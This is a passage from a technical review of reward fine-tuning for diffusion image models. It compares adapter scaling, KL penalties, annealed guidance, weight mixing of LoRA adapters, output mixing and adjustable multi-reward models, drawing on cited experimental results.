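where t counts down from T at the start of sampling to 0 at the end. With p = 2, the base model has all the weight at the start, 75% halfway through, 44% when a quarter of the chain remains, and none at the end. A larger p keeps the base model in charge for longer.

NVIDIA's guide to its training software, *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion with DRaFT+*, has users choose "base", "draft" (the trained model alone) or a setting such as "power_2.0", where the number is p. The formula is a power of the fraction of sampling already done, although the guide calls it an exponential decay. The guide's example also trains with a KL penalty before applying AIG, so a developer can use both.

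Jena and colleagues compared AIG, scaling and KL penalties on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), training each model on PickScore and on HPSv2. They used the version of DRaFT that follows the gradient through only the last step. For the KL penalty they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 50, each of which needed its own run of 32 GPU-hours, while scaling and AIG needed no further training. A KL weight of 10 gave good images with SDXL, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at such values and did best at 0.1.

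For the models trained on PickScore, AIG gave the best trade-off between reward and diversity on every measure, and scaling tended to beat the KL penalty. Scaling was competitive on FID, but its recall was low and its spectral distance high, especially with SDXL. This suggests that scaling down the adapters moved the average image back towards the base model's without restoring the base model's full range of images, a shortfall that FID alone would not have shown.

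For the models trained on HPSv2, AIG's lead was smaller and the other two methods reversed order, with the KL penalty apparently ahead of scaling. Clark and colleagues, who also trained on HPSv2, found scaling ahead, but they measured transfer to PickScore, whereas Jena and colleagues measured diversity. Neither method is better in general. It makes sense to try scaling first because it takes little extra compute, and to train with a KL penalty if the sweep of scales is disappointing.

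AIG got higher CLIP scores than scaling the adapter on most sets of prompts. The exception was prompts that asked for photographs. Reward training had made those images look more like cartoons, and AIG preserved more of that look than scaling did.

Jena and colleagues also ran a user study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes. People found AIG's images much more diverse and generally better in quality, with no loss of fidelity to the prompt. But the study compared AIG with DRaFT at full strength and without any penalty, so it does not show that people prefer AIG to a scaled-down adapter. The evidence favoring AIG over a scaled-down adapter all comes from automatic measures.

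### Why the timing matters

Adding noise to two different pictures makes them harder to tell apart, until they become indistinguishable. Sampling runs this process in reverse. Early on, the noisy array could still become a portrait facing left or one facing right, and a slight push can determine which. Jena and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution that has two narrow peaks, at −1 and 1. Repeated sampling from a heavily noised point reaches both peaks, but from a lightly noised point it reaches only the nearer one.

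An adapter at half strength still pushes every image towards the same pose in the early denoising steps. The user has to lower the scale further to restore variety, but this also removes the later changes to colour and texture, which had reduced variety only a little.

The tests by Clark and colleagues show that this division is only approximate, though. An adapter switched on late needed at least 10 to 20 steps to change the images much. When they instead used the adapter only at the start, they found that the early steps also contribute to the result. Leaving those steps to the base model therefore reduces the unwanted sameness but also loses some of the reward.

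Sorokin and colleagues measured this trade-off. They trained models with ReFL, which follows the reward's gradient through a single late step. To generate images, they ran the base model first and then switched abruptly to the trained one. The results below are for models trained on HPSv2.1, an updated version of HPSv2. ImageReward is another model of human preference, and variety is the average difference between images made from the same prompt.

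| Base model | How the 40 steps were run | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | CLIP score | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Trained model throughout | 37.80 | 1.163 | 29.81 | 0.172 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | AIG | 36.07 | 1.024 | 29.56 | 0.231 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Base for 10, trained for 30 | 36.83 | 1.070 | 30.10 | 0.220 |
| SDXL | Trained model throughout | 39.31 | 1.475 | 31.96 | 0.153 |
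| SDXL | AIG | 37.48 | 1.295 | 31.86 | 0.233 |
| SDXL | Base for 20, trained for 20 | 37.02 | 1.445 | 33.69 | 0.232 |

With SDXL, the abrupt switch raised variety by half and lowered the ImageReward score by 2%, while AIG lowered the score by 12% for the same variety. So AIG's gradual handover may not be the best schedule, although Sorokin and colleagues tested only one setting of it, which they chose to match the variety of their own method.

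An ordinary ReFL model needed at least half the chain to produce good images. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that it had learned to make its changes early because it ran the whole chain during training. Their method, ImageReFL, mostly trains the model to denoise partially noised real photographs. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the resulting model needed only the last 10 of 40 steps. In a comparison by 20 people, ImageReFL beat ordinary ReFL on diversity in all four combinations of model and reward, and on attractiveness in three.

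They trained the network's own weights, so they had to keep two sets of weights, which they name as a main limitation. A reward adapter removes this limitation because the user can keep one network and set s to 0 for the first steps and to 1 for the rest. AIG has to compute both models' predictions whenever it averages them, while a switched adapter needs only one prediction at each step.

Jena and colleagues point out that starting with the base model assumes a high-scoring image lies close to the one the base model has begun to draw. This is usually true when the reward is for style, but it may be false when the reward is for drawing four dogs, since the base model may already have laid out three before the adapter is switched on. A uniform scale could well be better for rewards like this.

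The adapter's scale can vary from step to step or layer to layer, but changing it cannot isolate the cases where the reward was wrong. *GARDO* (2025) tries to do something similar during training by using a measure of uncertainty to choose which images receive the KL penalty. After training, the adapter no longer contains the information needed to make that distinction.

### Newer models, and scales outside 0 to 1

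The direct comparisons of scaling with KL penalties all use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or SDXL, which are now old models. Research on newer models has mostly compared ways of training. For example, the FLUX.2 experiments in *Flow-DPPO* compare three KL weights but do not test whether scaling down an unpenalised adapter would do as well. *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* does test a range of scales, but only to make its comparison with DRaFT fair. The rankings from 2023 and 2024 may therefore not carry over to flow-matching models.

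There is even less evidence about scales outside the range of 0 to 1, which Clark and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Jena and colleagues all stayed within. In the bell-curve example, a scale of 1.1 moves the centre from 0.909 to exactly 1 and gives the highest reward, because the KL penalty had kept the model slightly short of its target. At 2.2 the centre is at 2, and the average reward is no better than the base model's. A real adapter might also gain a little from a scale just above 1 if its training was penalised or stopped early, but an adapter that already produces near-identical images would probably get worse. *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (2025) goes beyond the trained model's strength, but it extrapolates from the two models' predictions, so it is not evidence about extrapolating the weights.

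A negative scale subtracts the update from the base weights. In the bell-curve example, this moves the centre away from the target. In a deep network, it may not make the model avoid what the reward favours, because the network's output does not change linearly with its weights and training never tested the model at negative scales. Subtracting an adapter for attractive pictures might give plain pictures or broken ones. For someone who only wants to remove the reward's effect, a scale of zero is the better choice because it restores the base model's weights.

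## Mixing the weights of adapters trained on different rewards

The adapter scale controls how strongly one reward shapes the output. A developer who wants separate control over two rewards can train one adapter for each and add both to the base weights:

W = W₀ + w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the mixing weights and each B already includes its adapter's factor α/r. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, gave this kind of mixture its name.

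The usual alternative is joint training, which trains a single model on a weighted sum of the rewards. The developer has to choose the trade-off in advance, and every new trade-off needs another training run. The rewards can also be hard to balance. In their joint run, Clark and colleagues settled on coefficients of 10 for PickScore, 2 for HPSv2 and 0.05 for the aesthetic score, because the three gradients differed so much in size. With mixing, two rewards need only two training runs, and trying another trade-off just requires generating and scoring more images.

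### The procedure

1. Train one adapter per reward, starting from the same base model and changing nothing but the reward.
2. Score each adapter alone on both rewards. Rescale each reward so that the adapter trained on it scores 1 and the other adapter scores 0.
3. Set w₁ to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, with w₂ = 1 − w₁. Generate images from the same prompts and starting noise each time.
4. Plot one reward against the other and drop every mixture that another mixture beats on both. The remaining points are an estimate of the Pareto front.
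5. Choose a mixture on one set of prompts and report its scores on another.

Rescaling the scores doesn't change the mixed models, because w₁ and w₂ multiply weight updates, not rewards. It does affect which mixture looks best, because without rescaling, a reward measured in large units would dominate any sum of the scores.

The true Pareto front is unknown, so Rame and colleagues compare their mixtures with jointly trained models. A sweep in steps of 0.1 requires 11 mixtures for two rewards but 286 for four, so with four it is more practical to try random combinations.

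The weights don't have to add up to 1. Clark and colleagues show grids of images with weights up to w₁ = w₂ = 1, which applies both adapters at full strength. When the weights do add up to 1, an equal mixture of four adapters applies each at a quarter of its full strength.

### Averaging the updates or averaging the factors

The formula above averages the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂. Averaging the two B matrices and the two A matrices separately, then multiplying the results, gives a different model.

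If each matrix is a single number and the two adapters have (B, A) = (1, 2) and (3, 1), their updates are 2 and 3, which average to 2.5. Averaging the factors instead gives 2 and 1.5, whose product is 3. Writing the first adapter as (2, 1) leaves its update and behavior unchanged, but the averaged factors become 2.5 and 1, whose product is 2.5.

For weights that add up to 1, the average update minus the product of the averaged factors is

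w₁w₂(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂).

The gap comes from the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which pair one adapter's B with the other's A. Neither training run used these products. Their values are also partly arbitrary, because multiplying an adapter's B by any invertible r × r matrix and its A by the inverse changes the cross terms but leaves BA the same. The gap disappears if the two adapters share A, and it may be small if both runs started from the same random A and changed it only slightly.

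A useful extreme test of mixing software is to mix an adapter equally with a copy whose matrices both have every sign flipped. The two adapters have identical updates because the sign changes cancel when the matrices are multiplied, so correct code returns the original update. Code that averages the matrices separately gets zero for each one, which leaves only the base model.

Averaging the updates takes extra storage because the sum of two rank-8 updates can have rank 16, so it doesn't generally fit into a rank-8 adapter. A rank-16 adapter can store the sum exactly, with the two B matrices placed side by side, the two A matrices one above the other, and the mixing weights multiplied into the B matrices.

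Published descriptions rarely make clear whether the software averaged the LoRA factors A and B separately or the updates they produce. The image generator of Rame and colleagues is the exception, because they trained some of the network's ordinary weights without adapters, and averaging those is the same as averaging the updates. Their language models did use adapters. The formula they give averages whole networks, which suggests averaging the updates, but they don't say how they combined A and B. Clark and colleagues, Prabhudesai and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues all describe linear combinations of LoRA "weights" or "parameters", which literally means averaging the factors but could easily be shorthand for averaging the updates.

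### Why averaged weights can work

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless one, since the networks may do the same job with their internal units in a different order. Rame and colleagues rely on linear mode connectivity, the observation that if two models are trained from the same pretrained weights, weighted averages of them also tend to work well. They extend this to models trained on different rewards, with the working hypothesis that a mixture scores at least the weighted average of its component models' scores on every reward.

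The paper doesn't prove this in general, but it analyses a simplified case in which each reward is a quadratic function of the model's weights, with its maximum at the model trained on that reward. On the rescaled scores, a mixture with coefficients w₁ and w₂ then gets 1 − (1 − w₁)² on the first reward and 1 − (1 − w₂)² on the second. An equal mixture scores 0.75 on both, above the 0.5 that the hypothesis requires. Scaling down a single adapter gives the same curve, with the base model in place of the other adapter.

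If the bowls have the same shape, no other set of network weights can do better than the best mixture. Otherwise, another set may do better, because using one mixing weight for the whole network is a compromise.

In a network with two weights, suppose the two adapters differ by the same amount in each weight. The first reward is ten times as sensitive to the first weight as to the second, and the reverse is true for the second reward. The best solution takes the first weight almost entirely from the first adapter and the second almost entirely from the second adapter, and scores 0.917 on both rewards. An equal mixture sets both weights halfway between the two adapters' values and scores 0.75.

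This example is the worst case for its level of disagreement. Suppose the two rewards curve along the same directions, and let M be the largest ratio between their curvatures in any direction. If both rewards count equally, Rame and colleagues' bound on the shortfall of the best mixture simplifies to

((M − 1) / (2(M + 1)))².

This is 0.028 for M = 2 and 0.167 for M = 10, and it never exceeds 0.25. The analysis also supports rescaling the rewards as in step 2, because the best mixing weights then equal the importance the user gives to each reward. For example, a user who cares 70% about the first reward should set w₁ to 0.7. In tests on image captioning, this rule came close to the best available mixture.

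Like the argument for scaling an adapter, this one has the weakness of assuming that each training run reached the peak of its reward. It also needs the two models to stay close together, so that averaging their weights is nearly the same as averaging their predictions. The error grows as the square of the distance between the models. In *Diffusion Blend*, Cheng and colleagues measured the gap between the two kinds of mixing. Mixing still worked when Rame and colleagues doubled the training length for news summaries and captions, although longer training might be expected to push the models too far apart.

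### Rewarded soups in an image generator

Rame and colleagues ran their diffusion experiment on a 2.2-billion-parameter model similar in quality to Stable Diffusion. The two rewards were aesthetic predictors. One, ava, was trained on 250,000 rated images, and the other, cafe, on 3,500 real-life and manga images.

The base model generated 10,000 images. For each reward, the higher-scoring half was kept, and the scores were rescaled to a minimum of 0 and an average of 1. Training on those images used the ordinary denoising loss, with each image's loss multiplied by its score. It ran for 4,000 updates and changed about 10% of the weights. Each model and mixture was tested on 1,000 new images.

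The mixtures scored above the straight line between the two trained models' scores, as the hypothesis predicts, and also above the jointly trained models. Training on ava also raised the cafe score, but the model trained on cafe did poorly on ava. Mixtures that gave the cafe model a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 beat the ava model on both rewards. No mixture could beat a perfectly trained ava model on the ava reward, so this gain must come from something other than trading one reward for the other. Rame and colleagues suggest that averaging also smooths out some of the randomness of training.

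Mixing scored lower than joint training when a third reward was added, from a detector that scores how safe an image is. Low-quality images set off this detector less often, so the safety reward conflicted with the two aesthetic rewards. In captioning too, mixing had the greatest advantage over joint training when the rewards were similar. One proposed remedy for conflicting rewards is to train a model jointly on all of them, then train one specialist per reward from that model. This may give better mixtures, but removing the specialists by setting every mixing weight to zero would then restore the joint model, not the original base.

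The experiments that used low-rank adapters were on LLaMA-7b, a language model, and not on these image models. In them, mixing did about as well as joint training. Rame and colleagues measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. For news summaries the area was 0.367 with mixing and 0.340 with joint training, and for summaries of Reddit posts it was 1.176 with mixing and 1.186 with joint training. They also mixed two controllers for a simulated walking humanoid, one rewarded only for speed and one also penalised for large movements. These controllers were ordinary neural networks, not diffusion models. The mixtures again beat the straight line, but a controller trained on the average of the two rewards did slightly better.

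### Mixing adapters in Stable Diffusion

Prabhudesai and colleagues report the most useful early results for reward adapters in an image generator. They trained one adapter for the aesthetic score and another for compressibility, which favours plain images that make small JPEG files. These goals conflict, so the test is fairly demanding. The last two columns below show their scores rescaled as in step 2.

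| Model | Aesthetic score | Compressibility score | Aesthetic, rescaled | Compressibility, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic adapter | 7.13 | 5.57 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal mixture | 6.61 | 7.92 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Compressibility adapter | 5.32 | 8.32 | 0 | 1 |

The mixture scores well above 0.5 on both rewards and not far from the 0.75 that the bowl model predicts. Prabhudesai and colleagues conclude that a weight of 0.5 gives the highest overall reward, but they give scores for only one mixture, so another weight might do better. They also average the two raw scores, and the weight with the highest average would change if compressibility were measured in units ten times smaller. They did not compare the mixture with a jointly trained adapter.

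The other early demonstrations provide only pictures as evidence. Clark and colleagues mixed a PickScore adapter with an HPSv2 adapter at weights of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The images change smoothly from one style to the other, and the mixtures are more detailed and more saturated than the base model's images. Guo and colleagues show similar transitions for ShortFT. These pictures show that mixing doesn't break the model, but not how much of either reward the mixture keeps. PickScore and HPSv2 are also easy to mix because the two reward models are so similar.

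### A comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used adapter mixing as a baseline on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, a newer model that needs only four denoising steps. They trained four adapters, each on a different reward, by following the reward's gradient through the last two steps. The CLIP and ICT rewards measure how well an image matches its prompt, while HPS and HP predict human preference.

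PG-OT trains one model on several rewards. For each prompt, it generates 50 images in advance and keeps those that no other image beats on every reward. Training then moves the scores of new images towards those of this group. A vision-language model checks for signs of reward hacking and drops any reward that seems to cause it. It dropped HPS and later CLIP, leaving ICT and HP.

The table compares each method's images with the base model's. If each image had an independent 50% chance of scoring higher than the base model's on each of the four rewards, about 6% of images would score higher on all four.

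| Method | Weights (ICT:HP:CLIP:HPS) | Better on HPS | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP adapter alone | – | 57.3% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Joint training | 2:3:2:3 | 86.0% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Mixed adapters | 1:1:1:1 | 81.9% | 11.2% | 3.7% |
| Mixed adapters | 1:1:4:4 | 85.1% | 11.2% | 3.3% |
| Mixed adapters | 3:2:0:0 | 83.2% | 10.9% | 3.3% |
| PG-OT | – | 61.7% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

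Mixing ranks last on these figures. Even the HP adapter alone improved all four rewards more often than any of the mixtures. In a human study, ten annotators preferred PG-OT to the equal mixture 74% of the time and to the jointly trained model 80%.

The last mixture gives the HPS adapter a weight of zero, yet its images beat the base model's on HPS 83% of the time. The two adapters it does use, ICT and HP, reach only 49% and 57% on their own. Across the mixtures, the HPS adapter's share ranges from zero to 40%, but the results hardly change. Either ICT and HP combine in a surprising way, or there is a mistake in the table or the mixing code. Averaging the factors could produce unexpected cross terms, and Ba and colleagues don't say which average they used. Until someone explains these results, the comparison is weak evidence against mixing.

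It also tests only one use of mixing. PG-OT produces a single model with a fixed trade-off, so a user who wants a different trade-off has to train a new model.

### Taking one reward out of a mixture

A developer who still has both adapters can remove the second by setting w₂ to 0 and w₁ to 1, which restores the first adapter's model exactly. After an equal mixture, setting only w₂ to 0 would leave the first adapter at half strength. If one adapter was trained jointly on both rewards, the developer can't remove one reward's effect this way, because the adapter has no separate part for each reward.

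Removing an adapter can leave some of its reward's effect in place and change the scores on other rewards. In Rame and colleagues' image experiment, training on ava also raised the cafe score, so some of the cafe improvement would remain after removing the cafe model. Mixing in a little of the cafe model also raised the ava score, so removing it from the best mixtures would lower that score. This case therefore meets the standard for selective removal only in the weights, not in the behaviour.

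When Rame and colleagues tried weights outside the range of 0 to 1 on captioning models, the results suggested that a negative weight can push a reward down, not just remove its influence.

If the developer saves only the mixed update, switching it off still restores the base model, but the separate updates for each reward are lost. For example, an update of 2.5 could be the average of 2 and 3 or of 1 and 4. A mixture saved as a rank-16 adapter may still contain the two original adapters side by side, but multiplying out the matrices or compressing them to a lower rank removes this separation.

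Two mixed adapters can be separated with extra information. Someone who has the first adapter and knows both weights can subtract its share from the mixture and recover the second, apart from rounding errors. Two different mixtures of the same adapters are also enough if their weights are known. For example, if an equal mixture has an update of 2.5 and an 80:20 mixture has an update of 2.2, the first adapter's update must be 2 and the second's must be 3.

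This arithmetic fails if the software averaged the factors. In the earlier example, the averaged factors multiply to 3. Subtracting half of the first update leaves 2, and doubling that gives 4, but the second adapter's update was 3. To recover it, one has to subtract from the averaged B and the averaged A separately, using the first adapter's matrices in exactly the form that went into the mixture. A developer who wants to undo a mixture later should therefore keep the original adapter files, the mixing weights and a note of which average the software used.

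## Mixing model outputs, or training one adjustable model

Mixing adapters' weights creates a network that was never itself trained, so it may not behave like a compromise between them. The two main alternatives are output mixing, which averages the adapted models' predictions at each denoising step, and an adjustable model, which has a single adapter that takes the desired balance of rewards as an input. Both let a user change the trade-off after training, but only output mixing keeps a separate adapter file for each reward.

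### Averaging predictions at each step

Diffusion Blend, the output-mixing method of Cheng and colleagues, works as follows for two rewards:

1. Train one adapter per reward, with the same base model and KL weight.
2. At each denoising step, run the network twice on the current noisy array, once with each adapter switched on.
3. Average the two predictions with weights w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1.
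4. Use the average to take one ordinary denoising step, then repeat.

An ideally trained model follows the base model's direction plus the correction that perfect guidance would supply,

u = ∇ log E[exp(r(x₀)/β) | xₜ],

in which Diffusion Blend exchanges the average and the exponential. The logarithm then cancels the exponential, which leaves

ū = ∇ E[r(x₀) | xₜ] / β.

This expression is linear in the reward, so for the combined reward w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ it equals w₁ū₁ + w₂ū₂. Adding the base direction d gives

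d + w₁ū₁ + w₂ū₂ = w₁(d + ū₁) + w₂(d + ū₂),

because the weights add up to 1. The right-hand side is the weighted average of the two adapted models' directions. The same rule holds for the drift, the systematic part of the sampler's movement, because the drift depends linearly on the direction.

A similar argument covers changes to the KL weight. Dividing β by a number λ multiplies ū by λ, and

d + λū = (1 − λ)d + λ(d + ū).

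Averaging the base model's direction with that of a single adapted model therefore imitates training with another KL weight. Setting λ to 0.5 doubles the KL weight, and setting it to 2 halves it. (Annealed Importance Guidance also averages these two directions, but it changes the proportions during sampling.)

### When the approximation fails

Exchanging the average and the exponential causes an error if a change in the noisy array makes the possible final rewards more or less spread out, but not if it only shifts them up or down together.

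The earlier bell-curve example shows how large this error can be if we also let training change the spread of the outputs, as well as their centre. Each denoising step pulls the array towards some centre. Suppose a user tries to double the KL weight by averaging the base and trained directions equally.

| KL weight in training | Correct centre after doubling | Centre from mixing, heavy noise | Centre from mixing, almost no noise |
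|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.833 | 0.455 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.045 | 0.048 |

Mixing outputs halves the movement that training produced when noise is heavy, just as setting the adapter scale to 0.5 did, but it matches training with the new KL weight when almost no noise remains. Output mixing can therefore imitate a new KL weight better than scaling the adapter can, but mainly in the late denoising steps. When the KL weight is large, the error is small at every step.

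Cheng and colleagues prove an error bound that behaves the same way. It shrinks as the noise disappears, because the array then almost determines the finished picture. It grows when the KL weight is very small, and they warn that the method may fail in that case. Their experiments used a KL weight of 0.1 with rewards between about −2 and 2, so the bound alone gives little assurance that the error was small.

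### The Diffusion Blend experiments

Cheng and colleagues used DPOK to train rank-4 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with about 96,000 generated images per run. The two rewards were ImageReward, which they used to measure how well an image fits its prompt, and VILA, an aesthetic score that they rescaled from [0, 1] to [−2, 2].

They trained on 25 prompts about coloured objects and tested on 25 new ones, such as "A purple colored dog", with 32 images per prompt. The version published in 2026 repeats the test with 1,000 prompts. The table gives the results at equal weights, with the ImageReward score before the VILA score.

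| Method | 25 test prompts | 1,000 test prompts | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.22 / −0.15 | −0.22 / −0.14 | 5.46 |
| Weight mixing | 0.38 / 0.04 | −0.12 / −0.04 | 5.46 |
| Output mixing | 0.70 / 0.32 | 0.27 / 0.21 | 11.11 |
| One adapter drawn at random per step | – | 0.31 / 0.14 | 5.64 |
| Retraining on the combined reward | 0.75 / 0.34 | 0.34 / 0.14 | 5.46 |
| Guidance by search (CoDe) | 0.60 / 0.01 | 0.30 / −0.04 | 185.26 |
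| Guidance by reward gradient | 0.23 / 0.23 | −0.08 / 0.14 | 121.58 |

Output mixing came close to retraining in both tests. On the 1,000 prompts, output mixing and retraining each raised the average of the two scores by 0.42, while weight mixing raised it by 0.10.

The first test set was too small to support precise numbers. It produced 800 images per setting, but 32 pictures of a purple dog are little help in judging performance on other subjects. The base model's ImageReward score fell by 0.44 when the prompts changed, more than the 0.32 gap between output mixing and weight mixing in the first test. The two methods ranked in the same order in the larger test and in a separate GenEval experiment with 550 training prompts and 700 new test prompts. The evidence from a larger model, SDXL, is much weaker because that experiment used a single prompt.

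Weight mixing did surprisingly badly. On the 1,000 prompts, with the scores rescaled as in the weight-mixing procedure, it scored only 0.12 for ImageReward and 0.20 for VILA, compared with 0.77 and 0.59 for output mixing. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' experiment, an equal mixture of weights scored 0.71 and 0.85.

One possible explanation is that the software averaged the A and B matrices separately. At equal weights, this keeps a quarter of each adapter's update and fills the rest with cross terms, whereas averaging the updates themselves would keep half of each. Cheng and colleagues write that they averaged the network's "parameters", which could describe either method. The explanation would fail if the two runs ended with nearly the same A. Until someone checks, the experiment is good evidence for output mixing and weaker evidence against weight mixing.

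Output mixing's lead over weight mixing grew with the number of rewards. Its average gain was 3.3 times that of weight mixing with two rewards, 6.4 times with three and 8.2 times with four. Averaging the matrices separately could contribute to this too, since with four updates it would keep only a sixteenth of each.

In the same experiments, a single adapter trained on ImageReward approximated the effect of several KL weights, and its average reward stayed close to that of models trained separately at those weights. With λ above 1, it sometimes got an object's colour right where the retrained model had got it wrong.

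### Avoiding the second pass

With two rewards, output mixing takes twice as long as ordinary sampling, and with four it takes four times as long. Memory is less of a problem with adapters, because one frozen network can run with each adapter in turn.

The random method in the table removes most of the extra time. At each step it draws one adapter, with probability equal to that adapter's weight, and runs the network once. The random choices average out over many small steps, and Cheng and colleagues show that the distribution of images becomes the same as with output mixing as the step size goes to zero. A real sampler takes a limited number of steps, so the match is only approximate, but the measured scores were close. The method can't reproduce the effect of a KL weight below the one used in training, because the base model's weight would be negative, which a probability can't be.

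### Taking one reward out of an output mixture

After an equal mixture, a developer can remove the second reward by setting w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 0. As with weight mixing, this gives exactly the first adapter's model, but it doubles the weight of the first reward.

The developer can instead replace the second adapter's prediction with the base model's and leave both weights at 0.5, which keeps the first reward at about the strength it had in the mixture. The mixture was meant to optimize ½r₁ + ½r₂ with KL weight β. Dropping r₂ leaves ½r₁, which has the same optimum as r₁ with KL weight 2β. Averaging the predictions of the first adapter and the base model equally approximates that optimum.

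Neither method leaves any of the second adapter's weights in use, and output mixing never creates the cross terms that can complicate weight mixing. The two adapters still influence each other during sampling, because each takes as input an array that the other has helped to produce. As with weight mixing, the score on the removed reward may stay above the base model's.

### Changing the objective instead of approximating it

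Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, avoid the approximation by choosing a different training objective. It judges each denoising step on the assumption that the base model will finish the picture. Let Q(xₜ₋₁) be the average reward of the pictures that the base model would make from the next array. The ideal step is then

p_new(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) ∝ p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) · exp(Q(xₜ₋₁)/β),

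where p is the base model's step. Because the base model always does the finishing, the value of Q for the combined reward is exactly w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂. Raising each adapted model's step distribution to the power of its weight and multiplying the results therefore gives the ideal step for the combined reward.

If the two steps are bell curves with centres μ₁ and μ₂ and variances v₁ and v₂, the product is another bell curve, with

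1/v = w₁/v₁ + w₂/v₂ and μ = v(w₁μ₁/v₁ + w₂μ₂/v₂).

The model with the narrower curve has more influence. If the variances are equal, the centre is the plain weighted average that Diffusion Blend uses.

The method is exact only for its own step-level objective. That objective includes Q, an average reward without an exponential, which Diffusion Blend uses as an approximation. Even a model that optimizes the objective perfectly will therefore generally not produce q⋆, the base distribution reweighted by exp(r/β).

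Zhang and colleagues trained their rank-4 adapters with DPOK instead of the new objective, so the experiment does not test the exact case either. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same 25 test prompts as Cheng and colleagues, and a different amount of sampling noise for each of the two adapters. At equal weights, the method scored 0.61 on ImageReward and 0.26 on VILA, and took 10.14 seconds per image.

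They did not run Diffusion Blend, saying it requires equal variances. Its published scores on those prompts are higher than theirs on both rewards at all three weights the two papers share. The adapters were different, so this does not show that Diffusion Blend is better, but there is no evidence yet that the exact formula improves the pictures. The weight-mixing scores in the comparison match those of Cheng and colleagues to two decimals at all three weights, so they may be the same measurements rather than a second piece of evidence against weight mixing.

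### What DeRaDiff adds

Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, apply the same product rule to the base model and one trained model, in order to imitate other KL weights. For finished images the rule is exact, since the ideal distribution for KL weight β/λ is proportional to

p(x)^(1−λ) · q⋆(x)^λ.

This product is hard to compute for finished images, so DeRaDiff applies it at each denoising step, which is only an approximation. When the variances are equal, its steps have the same mean as Diffusion Blend's.

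Manujith and colleagues ran a larger test of this use. They trained SDXL at six KL weights from 500 to 10,000 (a scale not comparable with the 0.1 above), then used each model to imitate the others on 500 prompts. For λ between 0 and 1, the average PickScore error was 0.00036, or 0.15% of the score.

DeRaDiff's average error of about 0.00023 is less impressive than it sounds, because the retrained models scored almost the same. The model trained at 2,000 scored 0.2313, and those trained at 5,000, 8,000 and 10,000 scored 0.2311, 0.2312 and 0.2308. Using the first model unchanged would have predicted those three scores with an average error of about 0.00027. DeRaDiff was more useful on HPSv2, where it reduced the error by almost half.

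In a harder test, DeRaDiff started from the model trained at a KL weight of 500, which showed reward hacking. Setting λ to 0.25 approximated a weight of 2,000 and restored much of the detail and style of the model trained at that weight. Approximating a weight of 500 from the model trained at 2,000 was less accurate, with a PickScore of 0.2243 instead of 0.2273, and large values of λ produced visible artefacts. Manujith and colleagues also caution that two images can look different even when their scores match.

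Each SDXL training run took about 336 GPU-hours. To limit the number of runs, a developer could train once, use output mixing to find a promising KL weight, and train again only at that weight. The final model would need just one pass per step.

### One model with adjustable reward weights

ParetoSlider (Golan et al.) trains one model for all trade-offs between rewards, and the user supplies the reward weights along with the prompt. In the version for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the original model stays frozen while training updates a rank-32 adapter and two small networks. One network adds information about the reward weights to the model's timestep signal, and the other adds it to the image features in every block.

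The training method extends DiffusionNFT. For each prompt, the program draws random reward weights and generates a group of images with them. It sometimes puts all the weight on one reward instead, because random draws would almost never produce that setting. The program then scores every image on each reward, normalises each reward's scores separately within the group, and converts them into grades between 0 and 1.

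Let D₊ and D₋ be the two squared distances in the DiffusionNFT loss, which pull the model towards good images and push it away from poor ones. With reward weights w₁ and w₂ and grades g₁ and g₂, the loss for an image is

w₁[g₁D₊ + (1 − g₁)D₋] + w₂[g₂D₊ + (1 − g₂)D₋],

plus a small penalty for moving away from a reference model. Since the weights add up to 1, the expression simplifies to gD₊ + (1 − g)D₋, where g = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂.

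Suppose a picture has a grade of 0.8 for photorealism and 0.2 for looking like a sketch. If the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, its combined grade is 0.65 and the model learns to produce more pictures like it. If the weights are reversed, the combined grade is 0.35 and the model learns to avoid such pictures. The model can learn both behaviors because it receives the weights as an input.

The simplified loss also shows that treating the rewards separately matters only before the grades are averaged. Normalising each reward before averaging prevents one with a large numerical range from dominating. When Golan and colleagues combined the rewards before normalising, the range of trade-offs was similar, but the intermediate settings favoured photorealism too much.

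### ParetoSlider's results and baselines

The main comparisons use hypervolume, which for two rewards is the area of score combinations that a method's results match or beat. A larger area means better trade-offs, a wider range of them, or both. The tests used 100 prompts per task. The generation task balances photorealism against a sketch style. The editing task, which uses the model FLUX.1 Kontext, balances following an instruction against preserving the original picture.

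| Method | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| ParetoSlider | 0.870 | 0.574 |
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.827 | 0.459 |
| Separate models with fixed reward weights | 0.435 | 0.516 |
| Flow-Multi, one model with a fixed trade-off | 0.683 | – |
| Changing the text guidance | – | 0.561 |
| Changing the image guidance | – | 0.395 |

ParetoSlider came first in both tasks, but its lead over the best low-compute alternative was small. Having a language model rewrite each prompt to ask for a photograph, a sketch or a blend achieved 95% of ParetoSlider's hypervolume. Prompt rewriting used three settings and ParetoSlider used five, and adding settings can increase the hypervolume but never reduce it.

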